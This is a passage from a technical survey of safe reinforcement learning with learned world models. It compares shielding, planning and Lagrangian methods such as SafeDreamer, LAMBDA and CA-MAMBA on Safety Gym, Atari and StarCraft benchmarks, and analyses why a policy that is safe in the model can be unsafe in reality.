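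These explanations are plausible, but each depends on a single task, and results from a system called SPOWL partly conflict with them. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) found that planning reduced accidents during training on PointPush1, because predictions help the robot avoid leaving the box in a dangerous place. The trained policy did better than planning on DoggoGoal1, where a four-legged robot first has to learn to walk. Planning may therefore help a robot decide where to push a box, even if it is less effective at controlling the movements needed to push it.

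### Replacing only the dangerous actions

Classical shields come from formal verification and need a hand-written model of everything relevant to safety. In 2021, He et al. replaced that model with a learned RSSM and called the method latent shielding. An extra head classifies each latent state as safe or unsafe.

Before each real action, the shield simulates 10 or 20 futures that begin with the proposed action and continue with the policy's choices plus some noise. If more than 15% of them contain an unsafe state, the shield tries other actions until it finds one with a safe future. If it finds none, it picks an action at random. The agent also receives a fixed penalty instead of its reward whenever the shield intervenes, so over time the policy should need less correction.

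A shield with an untrained model can be too cautious. If the head happens to label every state unsafe at first, the shield blocks exploration, and the agent never collects the data that would correct the head. He et al. therefore introduced the shield gradually. In one environment, they left it off for 10 episodes, then used it every third episode, then every second, and finally, after 30 episodes, every time. Agents trained this way earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents with the shield on from the start. But this leaves the agent unprotected in the first episodes, when its policy is worst.

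The tests used two environments. In a small grid world with camera images, the agent must avoid red squares. In the other, a car must stop at the edge of a cliff although its controls sometimes stick. The table gives the number of violations during training, averaged over five runs. The last column shows the results for a shield that looks ahead using the environment's true simulator.

| Task | No shield | Latent shield | True-simulator shield |
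|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed layout | 2,306 | 1,262 | 0 |
| Grid, new layout each episode | 15,309 | 14,018 | 0 |
| Cliff, controls stick 10% of the time | 90 | 58 | 24 |
| Cliff, controls stick 50% of the time | 158 | 92 | 80 |

The latent shield prevented 35% to 45% of violations on three of the tasks. On the grid with changing layouts, it prevented only 8%, well within the variation between runs. However, the finished agent had far fewer violations per episode there (4.5, down from 33.7). The comparison does not separate the effect of the shield from that of the penalty.

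The agent with the true-simulator shield unexpectedly learned a poorer world model, possibly because it never entered an unsafe state and so had no examples of one to learn from. A very good learned shield could cause the same problem, since preventing accidents leaves fewer examples for training the cost head.

In these experiments the shield looked only two steps ahead in the grid and six at the cliff. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) illustrates the danger of looking too few steps ahead with a robot near two vats of acid. Looking two steps ahead keeps the robot out of the nearer vat, but it steps onto a conveyor belt that carries it into the other one, and by the time the robot is two steps from that vat, no action can keep it out.

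Approximate model-based shielding extends the look-ahead with critics. It imagines 15 steps with a DreamerV3 model, then uses the critics to estimate whether a violation will follow by step 30. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, which makes the shield less over-cautious but more likely to miss a violation. When the shield rejects an action, a backup policy takes over. This policy trains on imagined rollouts to minimise cost and ignores reward. An engineer with a reliable braking routine could use that instead.

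### How many futures are enough?

The shield estimates the probability of staying safe as the share of imagined futures with no violation. If the futures came from a perfect simulator, Hoeffding's inequality would give the number needed. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with a chance of at most $\delta$ of being further off, the shield has to sample

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

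futures. With a learned model, half of the permitted error has to cover the model's mistakes. That leaves $\varepsilon/2$ for sampling, so the requirement is four times as large:

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Goodall and Belardinelli set $\varepsilon$ to 0.09. At that setting, 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$) would require 228 sampled futures with a perfect simulator and 911 with a learned model. They sampled 512, which gives about 75% confidence with a learned model.

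The shield is meant to keep the risk of a violation within the look-ahead to at most 10%. To allow for estimation error, it accepts an action only if the estimated probability of safety is at least $1 - 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.99$, so at least 507 of the 512 futures must be safe. This threshold is strict for a single decision but guarantees little over an episode. If every 30-step stretch had a 10% risk, the chance of at least one violation in 1,000 steps would be about 97%.

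The bound also requires an extremely accurate model. For a look-ahead of $n$ steps, the 2023 theorem allows the model's distribution over next states to differ from the true one by at most $\varepsilon/n$ in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give any event. Here that limit is 0.003, and it must hold in every state. Even this limit is slightly too loose. If the real path is perfectly safe but the model assigns a 0.3% chance of a violation to each step, the predicted risk over 30 steps is 8.6%, which uses up nearly all of the 9% before any sampling error.

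Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, fix this by in effect halving the allowance. Their condition is a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon^2/(2n^2)$, or about 0.0000045 nats with the same numbers. They hope that the KL term in the model's loss will reduce the divergence, but DreamerV3's free bits switch that term off below 1 nat, so training may not come close to meeting the condition. They acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and suggest that it may only need to hold in states relevant to safety. In practice, the theorem helps to choose the number of samples, but evidence that the shield works has to come from experiments.

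### What the shield prevented

The 2023 experiments used five Atari games with safety rules added, such as not getting hit or not running out of oxygen. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. The table compares plain DreamerV3, a version with a Lagrangian penalty on cost, and the shielded version.

| Game | Violations, DreamerV3 | With Lagrangian penalty | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 18,745 | 16,802 | 12,638 |
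| DoubleDunk | 877,499 | 359,018 | 66,248 |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 174,217 | 132,147 |
| KungFuMaster | 427,476 | 567,559 | 10,936 |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 64,679 | 40,147 |

The shield reduced violations in every game, by 21% to 97% compared with plain DreamerV3. It also greatly raised the best score in two games, including Seaquest, where it rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Avoiding hits is part of playing these games well, so safety and reward mostly go together. Each agent had only one run per game, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

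Safety Gym is a harder test because the quickest route to a goal often crosses a hazard. When Goodall and Belardinelli applied their shield there in 2024, returns varied widely between runs. They think the task policy and the shield's policy were working against each other. The task policy steers towards the hazard, the shield brakes, and the task policy steers towards the hazard again because it was never trained to go around it.

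Their remedy is to train the task policy to avoid cost as well. The simplest version subtracts a weighted cost return from the reward return. Two other versions also reduce the influence of reward on the policy update when an action or an imagined rollout looks unsafe. On three camera-based tasks with five runs each, the shielded agents had 37% to 59% as many violations as a DreamerV3 agent with a Lagrangian penalty. Because both kinds of agent penalise cost, this comparison is better evidence for the shield itself than the Atari comparison with plain DreamerV3.

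The shielded agents learned more slowly. On PointGoal2 their average return was between 9 and 11 after 1.5 million frames, compared with 15.8 for the Lagrangian agent. Some of this gap may be temporary. In a run of 10 million frames on the easier PointGoal1, the two more elaborate versions nearly caught up, with returns of 19.5 and 18.7 compared with 19.7. The simplest version became unstable.

### A safe policy that imitates the risky one

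*Nightmare Dreamer* (Oseni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead deals with the conflict by making the backup policy resemble the task policy. Its agent has a control policy trained only for reward and a safe policy trained to keep cost low. The safe policy also learns to imitate the control policy. A separate network learns to identify which of the two produced an action, and the safe policy is trained to produce actions that this network attributes to the control policy. The safe policy should therefore keep working on the task where a policy trained only on cost might stop.

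Before each action, the agent imagines what would happen if the control policy kept choosing actions. It adds the predicted costs to the cost of the current state, and if the total exceeds a budget, the safe policy chooses the action. The published procedure uses one imagined rollout per decision. This is fast, but if a hazard appears in one future out of ten, a single rollout would miss it 90% of the time, while 512 rollouts would almost certainly include it.

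Nightmare Dreamer kept costs near zero on two tasks where the Point and Car robots earn reward for circling and incur a cost outside a boundary. Oseni and colleagues trained it for 1 million steps, compared with 10 million for the model-free methods, and report that it overtook them with as little as a twentieth of the interaction. The evidence is thin because neither task has moving obstacles, and Oseni and colleagues did not compare Nightmare Dreamer with SafeDreamer, any other model-based method, or the same agent without switching. As printed, the update rule would lower the weight on cost when cost is over budget, which is presumably a misprint.

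### A limit that moves with the policy

SPOWL, a 2025 method by Latyshev and colleagues, plans with a cost threshold that changes during training. They first tried fixed thresholds, but none worked well. When the planner included the critic's estimate of long-term cost, almost no plans met the threshold early in training, because the policy was still unsafe and the critic correctly predicted high costs. The robot barely explored, and reward rose only after the estimates fell below the threshold. When the planner counted only the next three steps, the robot explored freely but the planner detected hazards too late. Even a threshold of 1 over three steps permits about 70 violations in a 200-step episode.

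SPOWL therefore compares each plan with what its own policy would do. It generates several imagined rollouts of the policy and averages their predicted reward and cost, including the critics' estimates. A candidate sequence passes if its reward is at least as high as the policy's average and its cost is no higher. If none passes, the planner uses the policy's sequences. After the search, SPOWL uses the critics to compare the plan's first action with the policy's action, and the agent takes the planned action only if it is at least as good on both reward and cost. On the tasks tested, more than 60% of actions came from the planner.

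For example, if the policy's rollouts have an average reward of 5 and an average cost of 8, a plan with a reward of 6 and a cost of 7 passes. A fixed cost limit of 2 would reject it. As the policy improves, its average cost falls and the planner becomes stricter. But a plan only has to be no worse than the policy, so early plans can still be dangerous. Latyshev and colleagues report that violations still occur early in training.

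On PointButton1 with sensor readings, SPOWL earned more reward than SafeDreamer but was less safe. SafeDreamer finished with an average cost of 0.3 and a reward of 0.1, so it did almost nothing useful. SPOWL earned a reward of 10.0 at a cost of 5.4, and its cost rate during training was also higher, at 0.027 against 0.016. Unlike an RSSM, SPOWL's world model has no decoder or recurrent memory, and Latyshev and colleagues have not yet tried it with camera images.

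### Delay

All these checks have to finish before the robot needs to act, so SafeDreamer has BSRP-Lag as well as its two planners. SPOWL plans only three steps ahead, partly because longer plans take much more computing time.

Large video models are far slower than models with a compact latent state. In *DreamAvoid* (2026), a world model that helps a robot avoid failures takes about 2 seconds to predict 13 frames on one consumer GPU, even after training to make it faster. A robot moving at half a metre per second would travel a metre in that time. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes an attempt to plan with a large model for a four-legged robot pushing a cube. Even with only one refinement round per action and other shortcuts, running 128 parallel rollouts in real time needed at least 16 data-centre GPUs. The developers instead trained a policy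 inside the model, so that the robot would not have to run the model while acting.

Longer time steps also reduce computation. In *Valdi* (2026), each prediction covers three environment steps, so five predictions cover 15. SafeDreamer similarly reduces computation by repeating each action four times, but the robot cannot respond to a gremlin until the fourth repetition ends.

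## How much real interaction and harm does this save?

In published benchmarks, safe agents with a world model often reach a policy comparable to that of model-free methods in a tenth or less of the real steps. How much harm this prevents is less certain, because their cost rate was similar to that of model-free agents in one comparison, higher in another and lower in a third.

### Fewer real steps

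Yarden As and colleagues tested LAMBDA on six Safety Gym tasks, using images from the robot's own camera, a cost limit of 25 and five runs per task. LAMBDA trained for 1 million steps on PointGoal1, PointGoal2 and CarGoal1, and for 2 million on PointPush1, PointButton1 and DoggoGoal1. Three model-free methods, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and constrained policy optimization (CPO), trained for 10 million steps, or 100 million on DoggoGoal1. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to methods that keep each policy update small, while CPO tries to enforce the cost limit within every update.

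Across the six tasks, LAMBDA's reward averaged 1.53 times what PPO earned with no cost limit, compared with 0.70 for CPO and 0.11 for TRPO-Lagrangian. But DoggoGoal1 dominates LAMBDA's average, because LAMBDA earned 5.4 times PPO's reward there. Over the other five tasks, LAMBDA averaged 0.75, CPO 0.98 and TRPO-Lagrangian 0.38. CPO's higher reward is weak evidence in its favor, because its final policies exceeded the cost limit on all six tasks. LAMBDA earned about twice as much reward as TRPO-Lagrangian on the five tasks, with a fifth to a tenth of the data.

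This result is more impressive because the model-free methods had the advantage of receiving sensor readings instead of images, including readings from a simulated lidar that detects objects through other objects.

The most recent of these comparisons, from October 2026, measures the saving more directly. Shmueli and Shperberg tested CA-MAMBA, their method for teams of agents, on 12 StarCraft battle maps, each with a casualty limit of zero and with a looser limit, for 24 configurations in total. After 100,000 steps, CA-MAMBA had a lower average cost than both model-free methods on 23 configurations and won more battles on 22. Results on the same map are not independent, but CA-MAMBA had a lower cost than the stronger model-free method, MAPPO-Lagrangian, at both limits on 11 of the 12 maps.

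MAPPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO-Lagrangian for teams, first matched CA-MAMBA on both cost and wins at a median of 20 times as many steps. Results were compared only at 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 times as many steps, so the typical saving is somewhere between 10-fold and 20-fold. On five configurations, MAPPO-Lagrangian had not caught up even with 50 times the data.

With 50 times the steps, though, the model-free method MAPPO-Lagrangian had both lower cost and more wins than CA-MAMBA on 18 of the 24 configurations. The other baseline, MACPO, a multi-agent relative of CPO, mostly still did worse than CA-MAMBA. These results support using a world model to get a good policy early. They are weak evidence about which approach would eventually find the better policy, because CA-MAMBA stopped at 100,000 steps.

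The saving also depends on the kind of cost. When Shmueli and Shperberg assigned a cost to allied units moving too close together, CA-MAMBA after 100,000 steps won more battles than MACPO after 1 million on 9 of 10 maps, but had a lower cost on only 4.

On simulated walking robots, CA-MAMBA earned 2.8 to 12 times as much reward as the model-free methods after 1 million steps each. The model-free methods had almost no cost at that point only because their robots had barely learned to move. After 10 million steps, MAPPO-Lagrangian had exceeded CA-MAMBA's 1-million-step reward on one of the three robots.

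### Total cost during training

At an equal cost rate, an agent that trains for a tenth as many steps does a tenth of the harm, and LAMBDA's results roughly fit this pattern. As and colleagues report LAMBDA's actual cost rates and each method's rate as a fraction of unconstrained PPO's, so the other methods' actual rates can be calculated. On PointGoal1, for example, LAMBDA's rate of 0.034 was 0.483 of PPO's, which puts PPO's at about 0.070. TRPO-Lagrangian's rate was 0.405 of PPO's, or 0.029. The table shows these rates multiplied by the length of each run. It compares LAMBDA with TRPO-Lagrangian, which had the lowest average cost rate of the three model-free methods.

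| Task | LAMBDA, cost rate | LAMBDA, total cost | TRPO-Lagrangian, cost rate | TRPO-Lagrangian, total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 0.034 | 34,000 | 0.029 | 290,000 |
| PointGoal2 | 0.043 | 43,000 | 0.057 | 570,000 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.036 | 36,000 | 0.027 | 270,000 |
| PointPush1 | 0.017 | 34,000 | 0.017 | 170,000 |
| PointButton1 | 0.038 | 76,000 | 0.028 | 280,000 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 0.046 | 92,000 | 0.037 | 3,700,000 |

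LAMBDA's total cost was lower on every task, by a factor of about 4 on PointButton1 and 40 on DoggoGoal1. Its cost rate was higher on four of the six tasks, so nearly all of the saving comes from shorter training. LAMBDA was also unsafe during training, exceeding the permitted cost rate of 0.025 on every task except PointPush1, which it failed to learn.

These totals are only a rough guide to what an engineer would save. An engineer could lower a model-free run's total by stopping once the policy was good enough. But the model-free agents may well have had a higher cost rate than LAMBDA over their first million steps, which an average over a long run would not show.

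Shmueli and Shperberg measured total training cost directly on one task, in which two agents jointly control a four-legged robot and incur a cost when it moves too fast. CA-MAMBA accumulated a cost of about 23,000 over 1 million steps. MACPO accumulated 93,000 over 10 million and finished with less than half of CA-MAMBA's reward. CA-MAMBA therefore reached a better policy for a quarter of the total cost, but it incurred more cost per step, about 0.023 against 0.009 for MACPO. MACPO was safer over the first million steps. CA-MAMBA's episodes exceeded the cost limit by a combined 14,500, mostly between 600,000 and 900,000 steps, while its Lagrange multiplier was still rising from zero.

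Even the saving in total cost may depend on the choice of baseline. On the same robot, MAPPO-Lagrangian had an average episode cost of 0.1 after 1 million steps and 1.4 after 10 million. If its cost never exceeded 1.4, its 10,000 episodes would have accumulated at most 14,000, less than CA-MAMBA's 23,000. Its final reward was 1,580, not far below CA-MAMBA's 1,836. Its cost may have been higher between those two checkpoints, so the comparison is uncertain, but a model-free agent that learns slowly and cautiously could do less total harm than a world-model agent that quickly learns to run too fast.

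SafeDreamer did better in a 2025 comparison by Latyshev and colleagues, who trained every method for 5 million steps on sensor readings instead of images. They ran SafeDreamer, their own SPOWL, and PPO-Lagrangian twice, with a cost limit of 2 and with the usual 25. The table shows the final reward, with the cost rate in brackets.

| Task | SafeDreamer | SPOWL | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 2 | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 |
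|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 (0.016) | 26.9 (0.013) | 8.5 (0.022) | 14.5 (0.036) |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 (0.022) | 13.7 (0.028) | 1.8 (0.040) | 2.0 (0.057) |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 (0.007) | 18.7 (0.010) | 1.5 (0.012) | 4.4 (0.028) |
| PointButton1 | 0.1 (0.016) | 10.0 (0.027) | 0.2 (0.040) | 3.7 (0.039) |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 (0.013) | 31.3 (0.011) | 3.5 (0.021) | 18.4 (0.035) |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 (0.026) | 19.0 (0.029) | 0 (0.025) | 0 (0.038) |
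| AntGoal1 | 0.2 (0.022) | 38.9 (0.028) | 0.2 (0.022) | 5.1 (0.064) |

The fairest comparison for SafeDreamer is PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of 2, since both aim for a cost close to zero. On the five Point and Car tasks, SafeDreamer's cost rate was 28% to 60% lower, and it earned more reward on four of them. All runs had the same length, so shorter training cannot explain the difference. This is the best evidence here that a world model can make each step of training safer. On the Doggo and Ant tasks, the cost rates were about equal, but neither method learned much.

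In all of these experiments, the agents still learned about hazards partly by running into them. The methods ActSafe and SOOPER instead try to keep the agent within its limit throughout training.

### How safe is the finished policy?

LAMBDA was the only method to meet the cost limit of 25 on all six tasks, with final episode costs between 9.1 and 23.1. TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit on three tasks (only barely on PointGoal1) and PPO-Lagrangian on two. Limiting cost seems to have reduced LAMBDA's reward very little, since a version without the cost term in its objective got about as much reward on most tasks.

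Huang and colleagues aimed for much lower cost. They compared SafeDreamer's trained policy, BSRP-Lag, with LAMBDA on five camera tasks after 2 million steps, with five runs each. SafeDreamer earned a similar reward with 94.3% less cost. This figure measures the cost of the finished policies, not the harm done during training. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that training a new agent for every task incurs substantial costs, and they suggest pretraining the world model on recordings from several tasks.

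The 94.3% may partly reflect differences in tuning. Huang and colleagues gave every method a cost limit of 2. The LAMBDA paper used a limit of 25 and recommended retuning the multiplier's starting value and growth for other safety tasks, but the settings Huang and colleagues list for LAMBDA keep the original values of both. Huang and colleagues also gave the robots a rear camera as well as a forward one, and made the agents repeat each action four times instead of two. These changes applied to all the methods, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the scores are not comparable with those in the LAMBDA paper.

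For the tasks with sensor readings, Huang and colleagues reformatted the readings to make them easier to model. SafeDreamer also calculates the cost on these tasks from reconstructed readings, so a designer has to know the formula for the cost, for example that a robot is unsafe when its distance to a hazard is below some value. SafeDreamer had more reward and less cost than the alternatives on these tasks, but this doesn't show that it can learn what is dangerous from cost labels alone.

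A low cost means little without a reasonable reward, because robots in these tasks start in a safe place and one that never moves has a cost of zero. When Huang and colleagues tried different cost limits on PointGoal1 over 8 million steps, lower limits brought the cost closer to zero but tended to reduce the reward. The choice of limit can also change which method looks better. On CarGoal1 with sensor readings, Latyshev and colleagues found that CPO with a limit of 25 earned a reward of 21.6 at a cost of 25.6, while SafeDreamer earned 6.6 at a cost of zero.

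Huang and colleagues also tested SafeDreamer on three simulated driving tasks. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the track from above and incurs a cost whenever a wheel skids. In FormulaOne, it drives from a first-person view and must avoid barriers and fences. In MetaDrive, it has to reach a destination in traffic without colliding or leaving the road.

| Task | Agent | Performance | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|---|
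| Car-Racing | SafeDreamer | reward 763.1 | 0.04 |
| Car-Racing | DreamerV3 | reward 775.1 | 580.1 |
| FormulaOne | SafeDreamer | reward 25.3 | 0.43 |
| FormulaOne | DreamerV3 | reward 32.2 | 56.4 |
| MetaDrive | SafeDreamer | arrived in 100% of tests | 2.2 |
| MetaDrive | PPO with a penalty in its reward | arrived in 72% of tests | 14.1 |

Avoiding nearly all skids in Car-Racing reduced SafeDreamer's reward by less than 2% compared with DreamerV3, but driving safely in FormulaOne reduced it by 21%. DreamerV3 ignores cost, so these comparisons measure the effect of adding a cost limit to a world-model agent. They don't show whether SafeDreamer is better than other safe methods. SafeDreamer reached nearly zero cost after 200,000 steps in Car-Racing and 1.5 million in FormulaOne. In MetaDrive it trained for 4 million steps, but Huang and colleagues tested it ten times on the same road, with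 the other vehicles in new positions, so the result is weak evidence of how it would drive elsewhere.

In the StarCraft battles, no method met the zero-casualty limit at 100,000 steps. Only MAPPO-Lagrangian met it within 5 million steps, and only on one map. CA-MAMBA met 5 of the 12 looser limits at 100,000 steps. MAPPO-Lagrangian needed 1 million steps to meet 5, but met 8 by 5 million. CA-MAMBA's model also underestimated cost, a problem that affects any policy trained on imagined rollouts.

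### Tasks the agents failed to learn

On PointPush1, the box-pushing task, LAMBDA's average reward was only 0.3, about a fifth of PPO's, while CPO earned 1.6 times PPO's. Suspecting that the box was hiding the target from the camera, As and colleagues made the box partly transparent, and LAMBDA then solved the task safely. The model-free methods did not have this problem because their simulated lidar could detect the target through the box.

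SafeDreamer learned PointPush1 from images, with about as much reward as DreamerV3 and almost no cost. The extra rear camera may have helped, so the result is not clear evidence of a better model or training method.

SafeDreamer had more trouble with legged robots. Latyshev and colleagues write that it failed to learn DoggoGoal1 and AntGoal1 while model-free methods succeeded, but their scores after 5 million steps do not really support the claim that model-free methods succeeded. On DoggoGoal1, all the model-free methods had a reward of zero and SafeDreamer had 1.1. On AntGoal1, the model-free methods PPO-Lagrangian and CVPO reached 5.1 and 4.3, compared with 0.2 for SafeDreamer. Those two had learned something, but their rewards were far below SPOWL's 38.9.

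SafeDreamer failed on AntGoal1 partly because of a software limitation. It needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and this task can end sooner, so Latyshev and colleagues report that it could not begin collecting data. World models can control legged robots, since SPOWL learned both tasks. The recurrent state-space model is not obviously the cause either, since LAMBDA uses one and learned to walk to the goal on DoggoGoal1 in 2 million steps from camera images, without joint-angle readings.

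### How much of the saving comes from imagination?

Unlike PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, world-model agents train on imagined rollouts, reuse stored experience many times, and learn a compact latent state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning from Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (Hogewind, Simão and colleagues, 2022) introduced Safe SLAC, which helps separate the effect of imagined rollouts from those of the other two differences. It trains its policy and critics on latent states inferred from recorded experience instead of generating rollouts.

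Hogewind and colleagues tested Safe SLAC on the same six tasks as LAMBDA, with camera images and a cost limit of 25. They used three runs per task and took LAMBDA's scores from the LAMBDA paper. Safe SLAC earned more reward than LAMBDA on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. On PointGoal2, it needed about 40% more steps to match LAMBDA, but it was still improving and finished above LAMBDA after 2 million steps. It failed to learn PointPush1.

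On DoggoGoal1, Safe SLAC had a very high reward but slightly exceeded the cost limit. Tripling the learning rate of its Lagrange multiplier made it much safer but reduced its reward.

An agent without imagined rollouts therefore did about as well as LAMBDA with a similar number of real steps. This suggests that much of LAMBDA's advantage over the model-free methods came from the latent state and reusing data. The results for CVPO, which reuses stored experience but has no world model, partly support this explanation. In the comparison by Latyshev and colleagues, CVPO earned 10.4 on PointPush1, against 4.4 for PPO-Lagrangian and 2.4 for CPO, all with a limit of 25, but it did no better than those two methods on PointGoal1.

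The comparison with Safe SLAC doesn't isolate the effect of imagined rollouts, because the two systems also differ in their latent models and in how they update the policy. LAMBDA is also deliberately pessimistic, since it uses the highest of several cost estimates. Hogewind and colleagues argue that this leaves part of the permitted cost unused, and LAMBDA did finish PointGoal2 with a cost of 9.1 against a limit of 25. A less cautious LAMBDA might have earned more reward, in which case the comparison would understate the value of imagined rollouts.

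Imagined rollouts may matter more when the cost limit is close to zero. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, Safe SLAC's cost levelled off well above SafeDreamer's. But LAMBDA, which trains on imagined rollouts like SafeDreamer, also had a much higher cost, so imagined rollouts alone do not explain SafeDreamer's result. Other differences, such as DreamerV3's more stable training, probably contributed.

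Performance also depends on how the agent uses its world model. When As and colleagues kept LAMBDA's world model but replaced the trained policy with a planner that searched a short way ahead for safe action sequences, without critics, the agent did considerably worse. When the goal was out of view, LAMBDA's policy usually turned the robot until the goal appeared, while the planner seemed unable to find it. Turning earns no reward within a short search, but a critic can learn that it leads to reward later.

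The most direct way to test whether imagined rollouts account for the savings in real interaction would be to train one policy on them and another on recorded experience, with the same latent model, critics and number of real steps. Until someone does this for safe agents, it is reasonable to attribute the savings to the whole design, but not to the imagined rollouts in particular.

### The price in computing

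LAMBDA's 12 million imagined steps per real episode come from 100 updates. Each update takes 32 recorded sequences of 50 steps and starts a rollout from every step, with 15 imagined steps in each of five sampled versions of the model:

$$100 \times 32 \times 50 \times 15 \times 5 = 12{,}000{,}000.$$

With 1,000 steps in an episode, that is 12,000 imagined steps for every real one, or 12 billion over a run of 1 million real steps. SafeDreamer uses fewer, about 1.9 million imagined steps per episode with its listed settings. This estimate assumes that its "train ratio" of 512 has the same meaning as in DreamerV3, which is the number of recorded steps replayed for each action the agent chooses.

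Training LAMBDA for 1 million real steps took about 18 hours on one graphics processor. Yarden As and colleagues estimate that a physical robot would need only 30 to 60 minutes to collect the same data on the Point and Car tasks. Their estimate is probably too low, because it counts one physics simulation step per environment step, while the benchmark runs a varying number between observations. It also leaves out time spent resetting the robot. Even so, the robot would probably spend most of a training run waiting for the computer.

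Leaving out imagined rollouts saves some of this time. Hogewind and colleagues ran Safe SLAC, which leaves them out, and LAMBDA, which uses them, on the same hardware for 1 million steps of PointGoal1. Safe SLAC took 10 hours and 14 minutes, 23% less than LAMBDA's 13 hours and 20 minutes.

Model-free methods are usually much faster per real step. On a simulated two-legged robot, CA-MAMBA took about 4.5 hours for 1 million steps, while MACPO took 1.1 hours and MAPPO-Lagrangian took 0.7. The difference was larger in StarCraft because the battles are short and CA-MAMBA updates its networks after every episode. On a map with eight units per side, CA-MAMBA took 16.3 hours for 100,000 steps. MAPPO-Lagrangian could take about 2.5 million steps in that time at its measured speed.

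That is 25 times as much data, slightly more than the median 20-fold saving across the StarCraft configurations. If the other maps have similar timings, CA-MAMBA would have little or no advantage for the same computing time. A developer with a good simulator, where steps are fast and accidents harmless, might do just as well with the model-free method. CA-MAMBA's extra computing is easier to justify when each real step takes up a person's time or could break something.

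## Why can a policy that is safe in the model be unsafe in reality?

A policy trained on imagined rollouts learns to keep its predicted cost within the limit, but its real cost can still be higher. The cost head may underestimate the cost of a collision, the model may predict the wrong next state, or training may steer the policy towards situations where the model's errors make it look safe.

### A shortcut past a hidden obstacle

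Suppose a robot can reach its goal sooner by taking a shortcut past a large box. A gremlin moves around behind the box and is in the robot's way half of the time. A collision has a cost of 1, so the real expected cost of the shortcut is 0.5.

If the model predicts the gremlin in the way half of the time but the cost head outputs 0.8 for a collision, the predicted cost is 0.4. If the cost head is exact but the prior predicts the gremlin in the way only 30% of the time, the predicted cost is 0.3. With both errors it is 0.24, less than half of the real cost of 0.5. Wang and colleagues use a similar hidden obstacle to explain how a small error leads to harm. The latent state no longer represents the obstacle, so the predicted path looks clear. When the robot does see the obstacle, a delay in its controls may leave too little time to stop.

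Training a policy to minimise predicted cost also favours actions whose cost the model underestimates, even if the model is right on average. Suppose there are ten shortcuts, each with a real cost of 0.5, and the model's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten predictions will be about 0.35 on average. With a hundred shortcuts, it will be about 0.25. The policy learns to take the shortcut with the lowest prediction, but the real cost is still 0.5. The underestimate grows as training explores more alternatives, even though the model's accuracy stays the same.

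Researchers call this model exploitation. Averaging over more rollouts does not help. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Training in Imagination* that random errors in predicted reward cancel out of the policy gradient on average, while a systematic bias generally remains however many rollouts the agent uses. The same should hold for predicted cost, which enters the gradient in the same way.

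The errors also tend to be largest where the policy is trying something new. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a video world model on 427 hours of recordings from 210 tasks and found that its errors came mainly from gaps in the data. A newly discovered shortcut is likely to fall in such a gap. Once the robot has taken it and hit the gremlin, the collision is in the data and the model can improve. This kind of exploitation may therefore be temporary, but correcting it takes at least one real accident.

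### Errors that build up over a rollout

Each imagined step starts from the previous prediction, so errors accumulate. If the model has a 2% chance of losing track of the gremlin at each step, it will lose track of the gremlin in 26% of 15-step rollouts and 64% of 50-step rollouts.

*WoVR* (2026), which trains robot policies inside a world model, found that long rollouts could end in imagined successes where the real attempt failed. A policy trained on such rollouts learns to pursue the false success. *WoVR* reduces the problem by starting rollouts near decisive moments, such as contact with an object, so the model does not have to predict everything that leads up to them. Dreamer-style agents get some of this benefit by starting from recorded states. *Physical AI* (2026), an overview of the field, calls short rollouts from real states a useful compromise, because longer rollouts can connect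 an action to later consequences but expose the policy to more accumulated error.

In a recurrent state-space model, accumulated error can be hard to notice. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained such models on four simulated control tasks and generated 50-step rollouts. Rollouts that started in unusual states tended to drift back towards familiar ones, even though the real robot would have ended up elsewhere. The predicted rewards were systematically too high, whereas predictions were accurate when the model received a new observation at every step. Disagreement between several networks, a common measure of uncertainty, was high at first for the unusual states but soon fell to normal levels while the error kept growing.

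Berger and colleagues did not measure cost, but if most recordings show safe driving, the same drift would carry imagined robots back to safe states and make the predicted cost too low. *GroundedDream* (2026) gives a similar explanation for why two world models of robot manipulation, trained mainly on successful demonstrations, overestimated how often policies would succeed. The overestimate was largest for the weaker policies, which makes it difficult to use a model to tell a bad policy from a good one.

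### An exact account of the gap

Shmueli and Shperberg proved that the gap between real and imagined cost is a sum of two kinds of error. Take a fixed policy and run it for $H$ steps from the same starting states, once in the real environment and once in the model. Let $J_H$ be the expected discounted cost in reality and $\hat{J}_H$ the expected discounted cost in the model. Then

$$J_H - \hat{J}_H = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big( B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t) \big),$$

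$$B_c(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[c_t - \hat{c}(x_t, a_t)\big], \qquad B_V(t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[\hat{V}_{H-t-1}(x_{t+1})\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}\big[\hat{V}_{H-t-1}(x_{t+1})\big]\Big].$$

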